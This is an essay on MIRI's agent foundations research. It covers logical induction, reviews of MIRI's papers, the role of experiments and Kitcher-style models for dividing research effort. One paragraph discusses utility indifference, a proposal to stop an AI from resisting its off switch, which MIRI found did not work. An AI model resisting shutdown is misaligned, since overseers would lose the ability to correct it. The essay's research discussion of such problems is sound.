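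*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced these laws with a weaker requirement, which it describes using a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Every day a slow process proves a few more theorems, and the reasoner sets new prices.

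A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares. It must be efficient, which means that the time it takes to work out its trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. On any given day, its shares might turn out to be worth various amounts, depending on which of the unsettled statements are true. The trader exploits the market if there is a limit to how much it could ever be down but no limit to how much it could be up. In symbols, let V<sub>n</sub>(W) be its net gain on day n if W is the correct way of filling in the unknown truths, where W may be anything consistent with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if there is a number b such that

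V<sub>n</sub>(W) ≥ −b for every n and W,

while V<sub>n</sub>(W) takes values as large as one likes. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

This forces the reasoner to respect logic. Suppose a program will take years to run and can't print both 0 and 1, but the reasoner prices "it prints 0" and "it prints 1" at 60 cents each. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20. It will owe at most $1, so it is sure to make at least 20 cents. If the reasoner keeps making this mistake with other programs, the trader's profits will grow without limit. To avoid this, the reasoner must learn to give mutually exclusive statements prices that add up to no more than about $1, even before it knows what the programs print.

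The same pressure makes a logical inductor learn statistical patterns. Suppose it prices "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for a long series of distant digits. A trader starts with $1 and sells shares, risking a tenth of its money on each bet and waiting for that bet to settle before making the next. Each share earns 30 cents if the digit is not a 7 and loses 70 cents if it is, so the trader's money either grows by about 4.3% or shrinks by 10%. If 10 of the next 100 digits are 7s, the trader ends up with about $15. It can never lose more than its first dollar, and if the pattern continues, its wealth will grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore move its price towards 10 cents, as long as no efficient method can predict the digits better than that frequency does.

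Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a computable logical inductor exists. A commenter on Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) explains the construction. The algorithm simulates the efficient traders and combines them into one "trading firm", which can exploit the market if any of them can. The algorithm then looks for prices at which the firm has no incentive to trade.

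Such prices exist only if traders respond smoothly to price changes. A trader that buys a share at any price below 60 cents and sells it at 60 cents or more would trade at every price. Traders must therefore shift gradually from buying to selling, for example between 59 and 61 cents, so that at some price they do neither. When there are many statements, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in geometry, guarantees that suitable prices exist.

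This algorithm is impractical to run. *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* describes it as "extremely slow", because every possible efficient trader takes part in the market. Finding the prices is also hard. A search through every combination of whole-cent prices for just 20 statements would have to check about 10⁴⁰ possibilities. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves call it an "ultimately impractical" account of managing logical uncertainty. The algorithm wastes resources, has no method for choosing what to reason about, and guarantees good behaviour only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is.

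Although logical inductors are impractical, their single definition yields many properties that people had previously wanted separately. For example, a logical inductor can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without paradox. Consider the statement "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and the price should rise. If it is 50 cents or more, the statement is false and the price should fall. The inductor's prices for successive daily versions of this statement converge to 50 cents. Traders can't profit from which side of 50 cents the price falls on, because their trades must change smoothly with the price.

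The inductor also trusts its own future judgement. If it knew only that its price for a statement would be above 70 cents next year, it would price the statement at roughly 70 cents or more today. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper by the same team, lists this trust among the main consequences of the definition. A reasoner that works with probabilities can therefore have a form of self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for one that works only with proofs. But a logical inductor only forms beliefs, and the theorem doesn't cover decisions such as whether to hand control to a successor.

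The result attracted attention outside MIRI. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described it in his blog post *Stuff That's Happened* as directly addressing a question his readers had often raised. One of Yuan's commenters was disappointed that the algorithm cannot concentrate on a particular conjecture, as a mathematician would. Benson-Tilsen answered that if mathematicians have some efficient procedure for making inspired guesses, some trader uses that procedure, and the inductor will eventually guess at least as well. This is mathematically correct, but the inductor could take longer to get there than anyone can wait.

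### Newer work on concepts and trust

Gillen lists two of his team's current projects that continue these lines of research. One is about concepts and builds on condensation, a theory by team member Sam Eisenstat. Claude Shannon's information theory gives the length of the shortest description of some data, for a reader who unpacks it all at once. Condensation studies how to divide the description into parts so that a reader with a narrow question can answer it by consulting as little of it as possible.

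Suppose two towns have ten thermometers each, and each reading depends on the town's temperature and that thermometer's own error. An efficient filing system would have one card for each town's temperature and one for each thermometer's error. Working out one thermometer's reading would then take two cards, and working out all ten readings in a town would take eleven. The town cards behave like concepts because each one summarises what many observations have in common. Eisenstat wants to show that different efficient filing systems for the same information must have roughly matching cards. This could matter for alignment because it would give people a reason to expect that they could translate a machine's concepts into their own.

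The other project is Demski's work on trust, which takes the successor problem out of formal proof. Let P be one agent's probabilities and Q another's. A simple definition of trust is

P(X | Q(X) = q) = q.

For example, a farmer trusts a forecaster in this sense if, when he learns that she puts the chance of rain at 70%, he does too. He doesn't need to know how she arrived at the figure or what she will say tomorrow. A logical inductor has an approximate version of this trust in its future self. It is harder to say when an agent should trust another's actions, because the other agent might have different goals or might influence the first agent's judgement. Condensation and the work on trust both aim at new theory, so developers couldn't directly apply either to a language model.

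### The verdict of outside reviewers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, had twelve people review recent MIRI papers before it decided on a grant. Four were its own technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and eight were outside academics. Open Philanthropy thought that progress had been slow and, more tentatively, that other kinds of safety research were more promising. The advisers compared the combined output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It would have given $1.5 million a year if it had decided to help MIRI expand quickly.

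Logical induction was one of the five results that Open Philanthropy considered as a funder, but no outside academic reviewed it. MIRI had not finished writing it up and wanted to keep it private for the moment. The outside reviews therefore mainly cover earlier and weaker work, including the three papers in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews* (2016).

A paper on reflection in HOL, a logic that computer programs use to check proofs, impressed the reviewers most. It presents working software for something like the chain of ever weaker systems described above. An outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project, and called the results an important milestone. But the same reviewer noted that nobody had yet used the method on an actual program that updates itself. An internal reviewer doubted that the problem would ever arise, because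 they expected AI systems to reason by heuristics and use logic only when it helped.

"Inductive Coherence", a forerunner of logical induction, used an algorithm whose number of steps grew doubly exponentially, like 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup>, which is about 4 billion for n = 5 and more than 10³⁰⁰ for n = 10. A reviewer noted this and added that someone who stopped the algorithm early couldn't know how close its answer was to the final one. An internal reviewer made the more basic objection that the paper's guarantee was about ability rather than safety. A system with the guarantee could still be overconfident when it has to act, while a system that overlooks a pattern may be perfectly safe if it knows that it is unsure.

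The remaining paper was about learning to predict results that arrive after long delays. One reviewer thought any competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. Another found gaps in the proof, which MIRI then filled. The second reviewer also thought it odd, and perhaps self-defeating, to use unlimited computing power to study a problem that exists only because computing power is limited.

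Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed with much of this. He found neither of the last two papers compelling by itself. They interested him because one paper's method respected logical relationships, the other's learned statistical patterns, and the obvious ways of doing these two things could not be combined. Attempts to reconcile them led to logical induction. He also said that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. Existing theories of ideal induction were uncomputable, so he considered a doubly exponential algorithm progress because it was computable.

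Soares did not expect advanced AI to be built from theorem provers either. MIRI used logic because mathematicians already had good tools for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7". He agreed that probabilistic reasoners would probably avoid the Löbian obstacle, as people seem to, and said MIRI wanted to formalize that intuition. He disagreed with the advisers mainly about how hard it would be to align AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change what kind of AI came first.

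MIRI had also warned beforehand that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not the research was going well. Yudkowsky's comments, which Soares attached to his reply, help explain why. He thought that the techniques eventually used in a safe AI would have very simple cores, and that a difficult proof was often a sign of confusion about the subject. If he was right, the difficulty of reproducing a paper is the wrong measure of its value. Someone would then need to propose a better one, because a programme that expects bad reviews either way can't learn much from them.

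In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, assessed MIRI's research on ideal reasoning. If that research became mature and people did little other alignment research, he thought there was about a 20% chance that it would significantly help them build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10% when he took other research into account. He thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

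Dewey agreed with MIRI that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory, and that people should worry about any advanced AI they did not understand well enough to be confident in. But he had not found a case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix the behaviour of a real AI system. Few AI researchers supported the work, though some had adopted other MIRI ideas, such as corrigibility. He did not treat this lack of support as conclusive, because he thought MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy and few philosophers had adopted that either. He still wanted the work to continue at about its existing size, because hardly anyone else would do it and he valued even a 10% chance that it would be very useful.

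Soares replied that small mistakes early in a design can be hard to undo. In the 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Decades later, that choice was still a major source of security holes. He also said that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas AI researchers were already using. He gave probability theory as a better example of basic theory that engineers rely on. However, probability theory was useful in insurance and astronomy long before anybody applied it to AI.

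The advisers were most confident that the research would not help if deep learning led to transformative AI within about twenty years. Ten of those years have passed, and neural networks are now the basis of all the most capable systems, so that condition looks more likely to hold than it did in 2016. Logical induction is a better result than the papers the academics read, and a reviewer today would probably be more impressed by the mathematics. But it doesn't answer their main objection, because it also offers only long-run guarantees and nobody has used it to make a working AI system safer.

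### Whether experiments are relevant

Reviewers normally ask what experiments could test a theory. Altair's *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025) explains why he finds this question awkward. He is trying to understand something in the real world, so his work isn't pure mathematics. But he spends his time reading mathematics books, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and has never felt the need for an experiment.

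Part of Altair's reason is that the agents he is worried about don't exist yet, and building one to experiment on would be too dangerous. He doesn't think existing AI models show the phenomenon he is studying. He also thinks that what people already know is enough to determine the answers, just as axioms determine whether a conjecture is true. A chemist can't work out the structure of matter from everyday experience, but Altair has spent decades living among agents.

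Altair's model is the theory of computation. Computation does not depend on what a computer is made of, so once people had a good definition of it, they could prove things about it without examining any machine. Altair doubts that Archimedes could have done this, because nothing in his experience would have suggested the idea of a computing machine. But Altair thinks people in the nineteenth century, when Charles Babbage designed mechanical computers, could have worked out the theory without first inventing the transistor, if they had seen an urgent need for it.

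An anonymous critic commenting on Altair's post, a self-described outsider to AI safety, argues that researchers can already study two kinds of partial agent, humans and current AI models, and that experiments on the models are cheap. If a theory of agency doesn't explain anything about either, the critic sees no reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI, which will probably be messy too. Soares himself expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle with no clearly separate goal. The critic also thinks the most important question is which parts of a system's behaviour resemble an agent's, and doubts that anyone can answer it without observing the system.

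Another commenter, aysja, replies that many basic scientific concepts came from thinking rather than experiments. aysja's examples include Turing machines, information theory, Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal", an orderly structure that does not simply repeat.

The critic had already objected to such lists because people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that did not. When aysja answers that most experiments are forgotten too, the critic replies that experiments are supposed to work this way, because a failed experiment shows that an idea is wrong, whereas a theorem about the wrong concept is still valid and its author may go on to prove more of them.

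The critic's case is stronger in this exchange, though not in the whole argument. Aysja is right that a low success rate does not make an approach worthless, since a few successes such as information theory may justify many failures. This supports funding a variety of theoretical work. But someone who has spent five years on one theory also needs to know whether it is one of the failures, and they can't learn that from the general success rate. Many of aysja's examples also passed empirical tests later. Biologists found that DNA fits Schrödinger's description, and astronomers and physicists have tested relativity many times.

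### The comparison with computability

The strongest example on Altair's side is computability, because experiments played little part in it. Altair wrote that Alan Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters reply that Turing wrote his 1936 paper to settle a question in pure mathematics, David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide every statement of logic, and that the theory turned out to be useful for building computers afterwards. If they are right, computability is a good example of theory coming before machines, but a worse example of people successfully aiming a theory at a practical need. It also looks more like the lucky survivors that the critic describes.

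Mathematicians could check Turing's definition of computability without building anything, by comparing it with others. Alonzo Church had proposed a definition based on rules for rewriting symbols, and others had one based on building up functions of whole numbers. Turing's was based on an imaginary machine with a paper tape. The definitions looked very different, but they turned out to describe exactly the same functions. This persuaded most mathematicians that they had found the right concept.

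Agent foundations has not yet had a success of this kind. Causal, evidential and updateless decision theory start from reasonable ideas about choice but recommend different actions. If several independent definitions of agency were equivalent, that would be good evidence that Altair's comparison is fair, and checking it would not require experiments. Proving that efficient filing systems must have matching cards would be a step towards such a result for the narrower notion of a concept.

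Mateusz Bagiński, who was partly persuaded by the post, suggests in the same thread that agency might be more like the subject matter of complex systems research. Kleiber's law, for example, says that an animal's energy use rises with roughly the ¾ power of its mass. Physicists and biologists later derived the law from the way blood vessels and similar networks branch, but they knew what to derive only because someone had measured the animals. Bagiński thinks it is still an open question whether agency is this kind of subject. If it is, theorizing without measurement will miss the facts that most need explaining.

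Altair's later comments narrow the disagreement. By "experiments" he had meant things like training neural networks, not every kind of contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions are realistic. He wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, which seems somewhat at odds with his claim that current models do not show the phenomenon. Both can be true if current models are useless for finding the theory but could test it once it exists. After a little over three years he has no such theory, and he would not be surprised if it took a few more. This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants results now, but it also means that no measurement made today could show him that he is on the wrong track.

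### What a failed prediction would look like

Experiments cannot refute a theorem, so no AI's behavior could show that Löb's theorem is false. Claims that a theorem or definition applies to real systems can be tested, but they need to be more specific than the ones the field usually makes.

For example, no record of a real system's probabilities, however long, could show whether the system is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, so it could price every statement absurdly for the first billion days and still satisfy the definition.

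To make a testable claim, someone would have to add a prediction about speed. For example, a researcher might predict that as AI models become more capable, simple traders will find it harder to make money betting against the probabilities the models give for mathematical claims. The researcher could ask several models for the chance that each of 1,000 long computations will print a certain result, then let a fixed set of small trading programs, each with a budget of $1, bet against them. The prediction would fail if the programs made as much money from the strongest models as from the weakest. That failure would count against the claim that capable reasoners come to resemble logical inductors, but not against the theorem.

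Wyeth has already made one such prediction, that language models would be fairly good, without special training, at continuing the simple patterns that AIXI favours. In the thread he says that they apparently are, though he calls the evidence very loose. This is still more than most of the field can offer, because the prediction could have turned out wrong. But simple patterns are also common in ordinary text, so people with no interest in AIXI might have predicted the same result. A better test would be a case where the theory and common sense predict different results.

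Theoretical analysis can also show that an idea about agents doesn't work. In the comments he wrote before the 2016 reviews, Yudkowsky describes utility indifference, an early proposal by Stuart Armstrong to stop an AI from resisting its off switch by making it care equally about being switched off and being left on. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Benya Fallenstein found that it didn't work at all. Yudkowsky still counts this as progress, because anyone who knows why the proposal failed will not make the same mistake. This kind of analysis is a real check that takes few resources, and it rejects bad ideas that an experiment on current models might never have exposed, although it can only find the faults that people think to look for.

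The Löbian obstacle may be the easiest part of the theory to test, because an outside reviewer of the HOL paper has already suggested writing a real program that approves its own updates by checking proofs about them. Soares said in 2016 that a follow-up project was under way but had run into many practical problems with the proof-checking software. If engineers could keep such a program running through hundreds of updates with simple precautions, such as leaving the proof checker unchanged, the obstacle would matter less in practice than MIRI's early work suggested. If each precaution blocked improvements that the engineers badly wanted, the internal reviewers' belief that there are easier ways to avoid the obstacle would look much weaker.

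## What keeping a line of retreat means for research

Researchers can use a failed prediction only if they can face it. Yudkowsky addressed this in his February 2008 essay *Leave a Line of Retreat*. The title comes from Sun Tzu's advice in *The Art of War* to leave a surrounded army a way out. Yudkowsky applies the rule to a person's own beliefs. He advises someone who is afraid that an idea is true to first suppose that it is and work out in detail what they would do, and only then ask how likely it is.

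One of Yudkowsky's examples is a person who might lose their job but can't judge the risk because they can't bear to think about it. Once they have calculated how long their savings would last and looked at the local job market, they can weigh the signs of layoffs fairly. They can make this plan without believing that the layoffs will come, and Yudkowsky says he plans retreats from ideas he still thinks are true.

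*Planning the Enemy’s Retreat*, a forum post that builds on the essay, suggests that the technique works because people overestimate how bad it would feel to be wrong. It recommends also helping opponents see how they would cope with changing their minds. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Leave a Line of Retreat*, a later discussion of the essay, objects that imagining a different reality is not an argument about the real one. That is true, but Yudkowsky offers the exercise as preparation for weighing the arguments.

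His own career shows a weakness of the technique. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he recalls that in the late 1990s he wanted somebody to build a superintelligence as fast as possible, by any method. By 2001 he was also working on how to give an AI a morality, as a back-up in case his views about ethics were wrong. The back-up let him admit a 10% chance that he was mistaken, and then 20%. But because his doubts grew gradually, he could repair his reasons at each step and keep the old plan. He still wanted to start programming as soon as there was enough money. He now thinks he should have stopped and rethought everything from scratch.

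### Related kinds of caution

A funder who pays for two research programmes because either might succeed is diversifying. This can work even if nobody in either programme knows what they would do if their own work failed. A mathematician who works on a single theory has not diversified, but she has a line of retreat if she has worked out what she would do if that theory failed.

Option value is the value of being able to choose later. Even a perfectly unbiased person would want it, because new information may arrive. Yudkowsky claims that a line of retreat also helps biased people judge better now. In research, a partly developed alternative often provides both benefits, since it gives people something to switch to and makes the thought of switching less frightening.

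Tolerating disagreement is easier than either, because a department can employ a critic and listen to her for years without working out what it would do if she were right.

### The argument applied to agent foundations

Remmelt (2024), in *What is AI Safety’s line of retreat?*, asks what people should do if alignment research does not catch up with AI capabilities. The post gives several possible reasons, including that researchers can solve some subproblems only one after another, but it asks the question without answering it. It is also about AI safety as a whole. Nobody seems to have applied the phrase to agent foundations in particular. A reconstruction of the argument would have four premises:

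1. Agent foundations may fail.
2. People may recognise the failure late.
3. Alternatives take years to build.
4. Researchers with nowhere else to go judge their own programme poorly.

The conclusion is that some people should start developing alternatives before there is decisive evidence against agent foundations.

Defenders and critics of the field mostly accept the first premise. The second follows because few experiments could show that a theory is on the wrong track. Six years after MIRI published its agenda, most of the answers to *What are some alternative approaches to agent foundations* were only a paragraph or two long. They included studying how ideas spread between minds and modelling how people do philosophy. Researchers who had to give up agent foundations at that point would have had little more than these sketches to start from.

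In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares supports the third premise. He thinks that work like Einstein's general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry usually requires a researcher to withdraw for several years and rebuild the basic concepts, and that extra people can't speed this up much. If an alternative needs six years of such work and only four remain when people recognise that the main approach has failed, hiring a thousand researchers will not help, though two who had started three years earlier might have been enough.

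The fourth premise has the weakest support. Yudkowsky's essay illustrates it with jobs and religious belief but offers no studies of scientists. Someone who would lose their salary, colleagues and the use of most of their expertise would plausibly tend to find the latest result encouraging. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, calls the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and says many of its ideas have become foundational to discussions of agency. Open Philanthropy's advisers had a much lower opinion of the earlier work. The employee may be right, since work can be influential without making much technical progress, but people whose careers depend on a programme are not ideally placed to judge it.

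MIRI's change of course shows that the fourth premise is at most a tendency, although its leaders had other work to move to, in policy and public communication. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* wondered whether staff whom MIRI had probably recruited for their technical knowledge could do work that needs quite different skills. A research group's line of retreat has to include jobs its members can do. If the fourth premise is false, the other three are still a reason to develop alternatives, but only for their option value.

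### How scientists might divide their work

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) asks when a scientific community should have some members working on an idea that everybody considers inferior. He imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that an individual has a better chance with X-rays, so every chemist uses them. But only model-building would reveal this structure, so they never find it.

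Kitcher also gives historical examples. By the 1790s, Joseph Priestley was one of a handful of chemists who still defended phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. In the 1920s and 1930s, Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift, although geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. Kitcher thinks each man's scientific community was better off for having him, even if he wasn't following the evidence of his time, and although only du Toit turned out to be right.

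A scientist could believe the better-supported theory while working on the other one. Kitcher accepts this distinction between believing a theory and working on it, but says that working on the less-supported theory makes sense only for someone who cares about what the whole community will discover. A scientist who wanted only to hold true beliefs herself would work on the theory more likely to be true.

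In Kitcher's simplest model, the chance that a method succeeds when n people work on it is p(1 − e<sup>−kn</sup>). Here p is the chance of success with unlimited labour, and k measures how quickly the method responds to effort. Each new person adds less than the one before. Suppose there are N people and two methods that can't both succeed. The best division is the one at which an extra person would add the same amount to either method:

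p₁ke<sup>−kn</sup> = p₂ke<sup>−k(N−n)</sup>

Taking logarithms and solving for n, the number of people on the first method, gives

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

Some people should work on the second method whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. A large community should therefore split its effort even when one method looks considerably better, but a small one should not.

### Forty researchers

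Suppose 40 researchers are available, k is 1/20, and p is 0.3 for agent foundations (approach A) and 0.1 for another foundational programme (approach B). These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

If all 40 people work on A, the chance of success is 0.3(1 − e<sup>−2</sup>), or about 0.259. The 40th person adds only 0.002 to it, while the first person to work on B would add 0.005. Kitcher's formula gives n = (2 + ln 3)/0.1, so about 31 people should work on A and 9 on B. A's chance of success is then 0.236 and B's is 0.036. The chance that at least one of them succeeds depends on how the two outcomes are related.

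| Assumption | All 40 on A | 31 on A and 9 on B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B can't both succeed | 0.259 | 0.273 |
| A and B succeed independently | 0.259 | 0.264 |
| B succeeds only where A does | 0.259 | 0.236 |

If the approaches are independent, dividing the work raises the chance of success by only half a percentage point. If B can succeed only where A does, dividing the work lowers the chance by more than two points. The approaches could be linked in this way if both assumed that goals have a clean mathematical definition and the assumption was false. An alternative is therefore much more useful if it would fail for different reasons. The best division also depends on the size of the field, and with fewer than 22 researchers the formula would put everyone on A.

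Kitcher also considers a case where people must eventually accept one of two incompatible theories. Suppose the first has an 80% chance of being true and the second 20%. Working only on the first gains u if it is true and loses u if it is false, so its expected value is 0.8u − 0.2u = 0.6u. If developing both has a 50% chance of showing which theory is true, and success is worth 0.8u because some of the work went into the false theory, the expected value is 0.4u. It is therefore better to work only on the first.

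But in Kitcher's model, a wrong choice only wastes the scientists' effort. Building a superintelligence on the wrong theory could be far worse. If the loss were 5u, working only on the first theory would be worth 0.8u − 0.2 × 5u = −0.2u, and developing both would be clearly better. This is a stronger reason for developing a second theory than the half-point gain in the table, provided people would wait for the result before building anything.

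### Who would work on the second approach

Kitcher suggests that ambition could produce a good division of labour. Suppose there is a prize for finding the molecule's structure, and everyone who uses the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A chemist who uses the popular method has many competitors, so she may do better by switching. When methods respond quickly to effort, the community settles close to a division in which p₁N/(p₁ + p₂) people use the first method. In the example, that is 30 of the 40 chemists, which is almost ideal.

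In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) similarly argues that the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first serves to spread resources among research programmes in a way that benefits society.

With 40 researchers, however, the two approaches respond too slowly for this to work. If everyone is on A, each person's chance of winning the prize is 0.259/40, or about 0.65%. The first person to move to B would have only a 0.49% chance, so nobody would move, although the table shows that the community could do slightly better if nine people did. Ambitious researchers would start to move only if the field had about 59 members. Until then, a funder would have to pay somebody to work on B, or a few researchers would have to volunteer.

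Alignment also breaks Kitcher's assumption that everyone can recognise a correct answer. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that present-day civilisation cannot tell whether alignment work is "real or bogus". If Yudkowsky is right, nobody knows who deserves the prize, and credit will go to whatever looks most like progress. The philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have questioned another of Kitcher's assumptions, that scientists know what everybody else is working on and how likely each project is to succeed.

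### Giving up too early

In the models of Kitcher and Strevens, the scientists already know how promising each approach is. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied communities that have to find this out. His simulated scientists choose between two methods, see their own results and those of their colleagues, and use whichever method looks better. If everybody sees every result immediately, a run of unlucky results can lead them all to abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake.

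Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%. In a trial with ten patients, there is about a 17% chance that the new treatment will cure four or fewer and so look worse than the old one. If every hospital relies on this one trial, they will all reject the better treatment about one time in six. If three hospitals each run a trial before hearing the others' results, the chance that all three get such a bad result is less than 0.5%.

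Zollman found that communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more often right. Strong initial opinions also helped, because stubborn scientists kept testing a method after others had lost interest. But disagreement was useful only if it eventually ended, and when scientists were both stubborn and poorly connected, it could last so long that the community did badly. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a 2013 review of these models, concludes that many of the benefits of dividing scientific work come from differences among the scientists.

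These models support patience with agent foundations as much as they support alternatives to it. At least one researcher has complained that when MIRI lost hope, many people concluded that everything resembling its approach was doomed. If so, one organisation's verdict influenced people who should have examined the evidence for themselves. People could dismiss an alternative in the same way after one disappointing project.

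### A range of bets within the field

Some people in agent foundations already want the field to be more varied. Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott (2023), in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, agreed that it should make a wide range of very specific bets. Gietelink Oldenziel compares this to venture capital. He thinks scientific progress often comes from small groups that spend years building specialised knowledge, and that outsiders can rarely tell which groups are making progress. He estimates that at least 90% of academic work in science and engineering is irrelevant or bad, but thinks the rest justifies the search.

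Ammann wants the field to use many methods but concentrate on a narrow set of questions. She favors many methods because every approach has to ignore some details of agency, and nobody knows in advance which ones are safe to ignore. Researchers who ignore different details can check one another's conclusions, as long as they talk to each other. MacDermott thinks that few people have tried to develop better mathematical accounts of agency, so there is little evidence yet that it can't be done.

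The three set aside whether agent foundations is valuable and discussed how to strengthen it if it is, so they propose diversifying only within the programme. That would help if one theory of agency failed and another succeeded, but it would help little if there were no good theory of agency to find, because all the theories would then fail together.

MacDermott briefly suggests something closer to a line of retreat. He proposes sending junior alignment researchers to assist senior scientists in fields such as complexity science and information theory, so they can look for connections together. He calls this "Reverse MATS", after a training programme in which senior alignment researchers mentor junior ones. He also wonders whether agency is the right focus, and suggests explaining the basic problems of alignment to the scientists and letting them decide whether studying agency is a good way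 to approach those problems. Since these scientists already have years of expertise, the scheme might also shorten the time needed to build an alternative.

### Objections to keeping a reserve

Sun Tzu also gives the opposite advice. In *The Annotated Art of War*, he describes a leader who takes his army deep into enemy territory and removes its means of retreat. *The Courage of Despair* (2018), a blog post about leadership, gives the example of Hernán Cortés burning his ships. It also quotes Sun Tzu's reason for leaving the enemy a way out, which is that trapped soldiers fight with the courage of despair. By the same logic, researchers with a comfortable alternative might not try as hard.

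But although determination can help an army win a battle, it can't make a false conjecture true. It is valuable when an approach can work, but makes people waste more time when the approach can't. *Conviction without self-deception* argues that people can separate the feeling of certainty from their estimate of success, and so throw themselves into a project without predicting that it will succeed. Not everyone will find this easy, but they may not need to do it, because a field can have a line of retreat even if some of its members refuse to think about one. Du Toit, for example, could devote himself to continental drift while most geologists worked on other things.

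Another objection is that alternatives take people away from the best approach. In the example, moving nine researchers does lower A's chance of success, from 0.259 to 0.236. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on what those nine people can achieve on the alternatives.

The 9 researchers on B might achieve nothing. Suppose the first 10 researchers on any approach only get it to the point where others can make progress. With all 40 on A, 30 of them are productive and the chance of success is 0.233. With the 31/9 split, 21 people on A are productive and nobody on B is, so the chance falls to 0.195. Moving two more people to B gets it past the threshold but lowers the chance further, to about 0.188, so in a field this small, everyone should work on A.

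The result changes as the field grows. With 80 researchers and the same threshold, putting everyone on A gives 0.291, while putting 51 on A and 29 on B gives about 0.307 if the approaches are independent. Kitcher notes a related problem: one person leaving a popular method may not be enough to get another started. His solution is for the head of a laboratory to move the whole laboratory at once.

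A small field can still prepare for such a move with little effort. Two people could spend a few months working out which problems an alternative should tackle first, what its researchers would need to learn, and who could teach them. This could save a year or more if the field later had to switch, though it would not give B a real chance of success on its own. This plan is closer to what Yudkowsky recommends than a permanent second team would be.

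The remaining danger is that alternatives will attract people because their problems are easier. A researcher who has proved nothing about agency for three years may be glad to move to a subject where she can publish every few months. She might be leaving only because the work is hard, but her departure would look like a judgement about agent foundations. Gietelink Oldenziel warns that some researchers use "alignment" as a label for whatever they already wanted to study.

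Agent foundations has this problem too. Ammann has seen people become absorbed in the puzzles of agency without connecting them to the risks of AI. It would help if researchers in every programme, including agent foundations, said which alignment problem their work would solve if it succeeded, and if the same people reviewed all the answers. This would favour programmes whose researchers explain them well, so reviewers would also need to check, a few years later, what each programme had done about its stated problem.

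### When to retreat

The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to judge whether a research programme is in trouble. He thought a programme has a hard core of ideas that its supporters will not give up, surrounded by other assumptions that they change when something goes wrong. He called a programme progressive if these changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. For example, phlogiston theory held that metals lose phlogiston when they burn in air, but the metals gain weight. Some chemists replied that phlogiston had negative weight, which protected the theory without leading to new discoveries.

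Agent foundations makes few predictions, so the nearest equivalent to a successful prediction is a new idea that solves problems it was not designed for. Logical induction does well by this standard because many properties followed from its definition. MIRI's advance warning about bad reviews is more like a protective assumption, even if it was true. A programme that produced many such warnings and few results like logical induction would be degenerating.

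Lakatos thought scientists could reasonably stay in a degenerating programme if they were honest about its record, because some programmes recover. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that this gives no rule for when to stop. Lakatos's standard is still useful to funders, who have to decide how many people to support even if each person could reasonably continue.

Kitcher's model can supply a numerical rule, at least in principle. Suppose that A has a 0.3 chance of being workable at all, and that if it is, n researchers will succeed with probability 1 − e<sup>−n/20</sup>. If they try and fail, the chance that A is workable falls to

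0.3e<sup>−n/20</sup> / (0.3e<sup>−n/20</sup> + 0.7).

After 27 researchers have failed, A's chance is about 0.10, the same as B's initial chance. But if A responds more slowly to effort, so that the 20 in the formula should be 100, the same failure lowers A's chance only to about 0.25. Supporters who expect slow progress can therefore stay confident for much longer, which is reasonable if they gave the larger figure at the start. If they adopt it only after the disappointments, they are repairing the plan as Yudkowsky did in 2001.

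This is why writing down the criteria in advance matters. For example, Eisenstat's team could say now what it would do if someone found two equally efficient filing systems whose cards did not match. It could also say how many years could pass without a proof that the cards must match before it became less confident in that claim. A counterexample would be a mathematical success, but it would weaken the case that the project can help with alignment.

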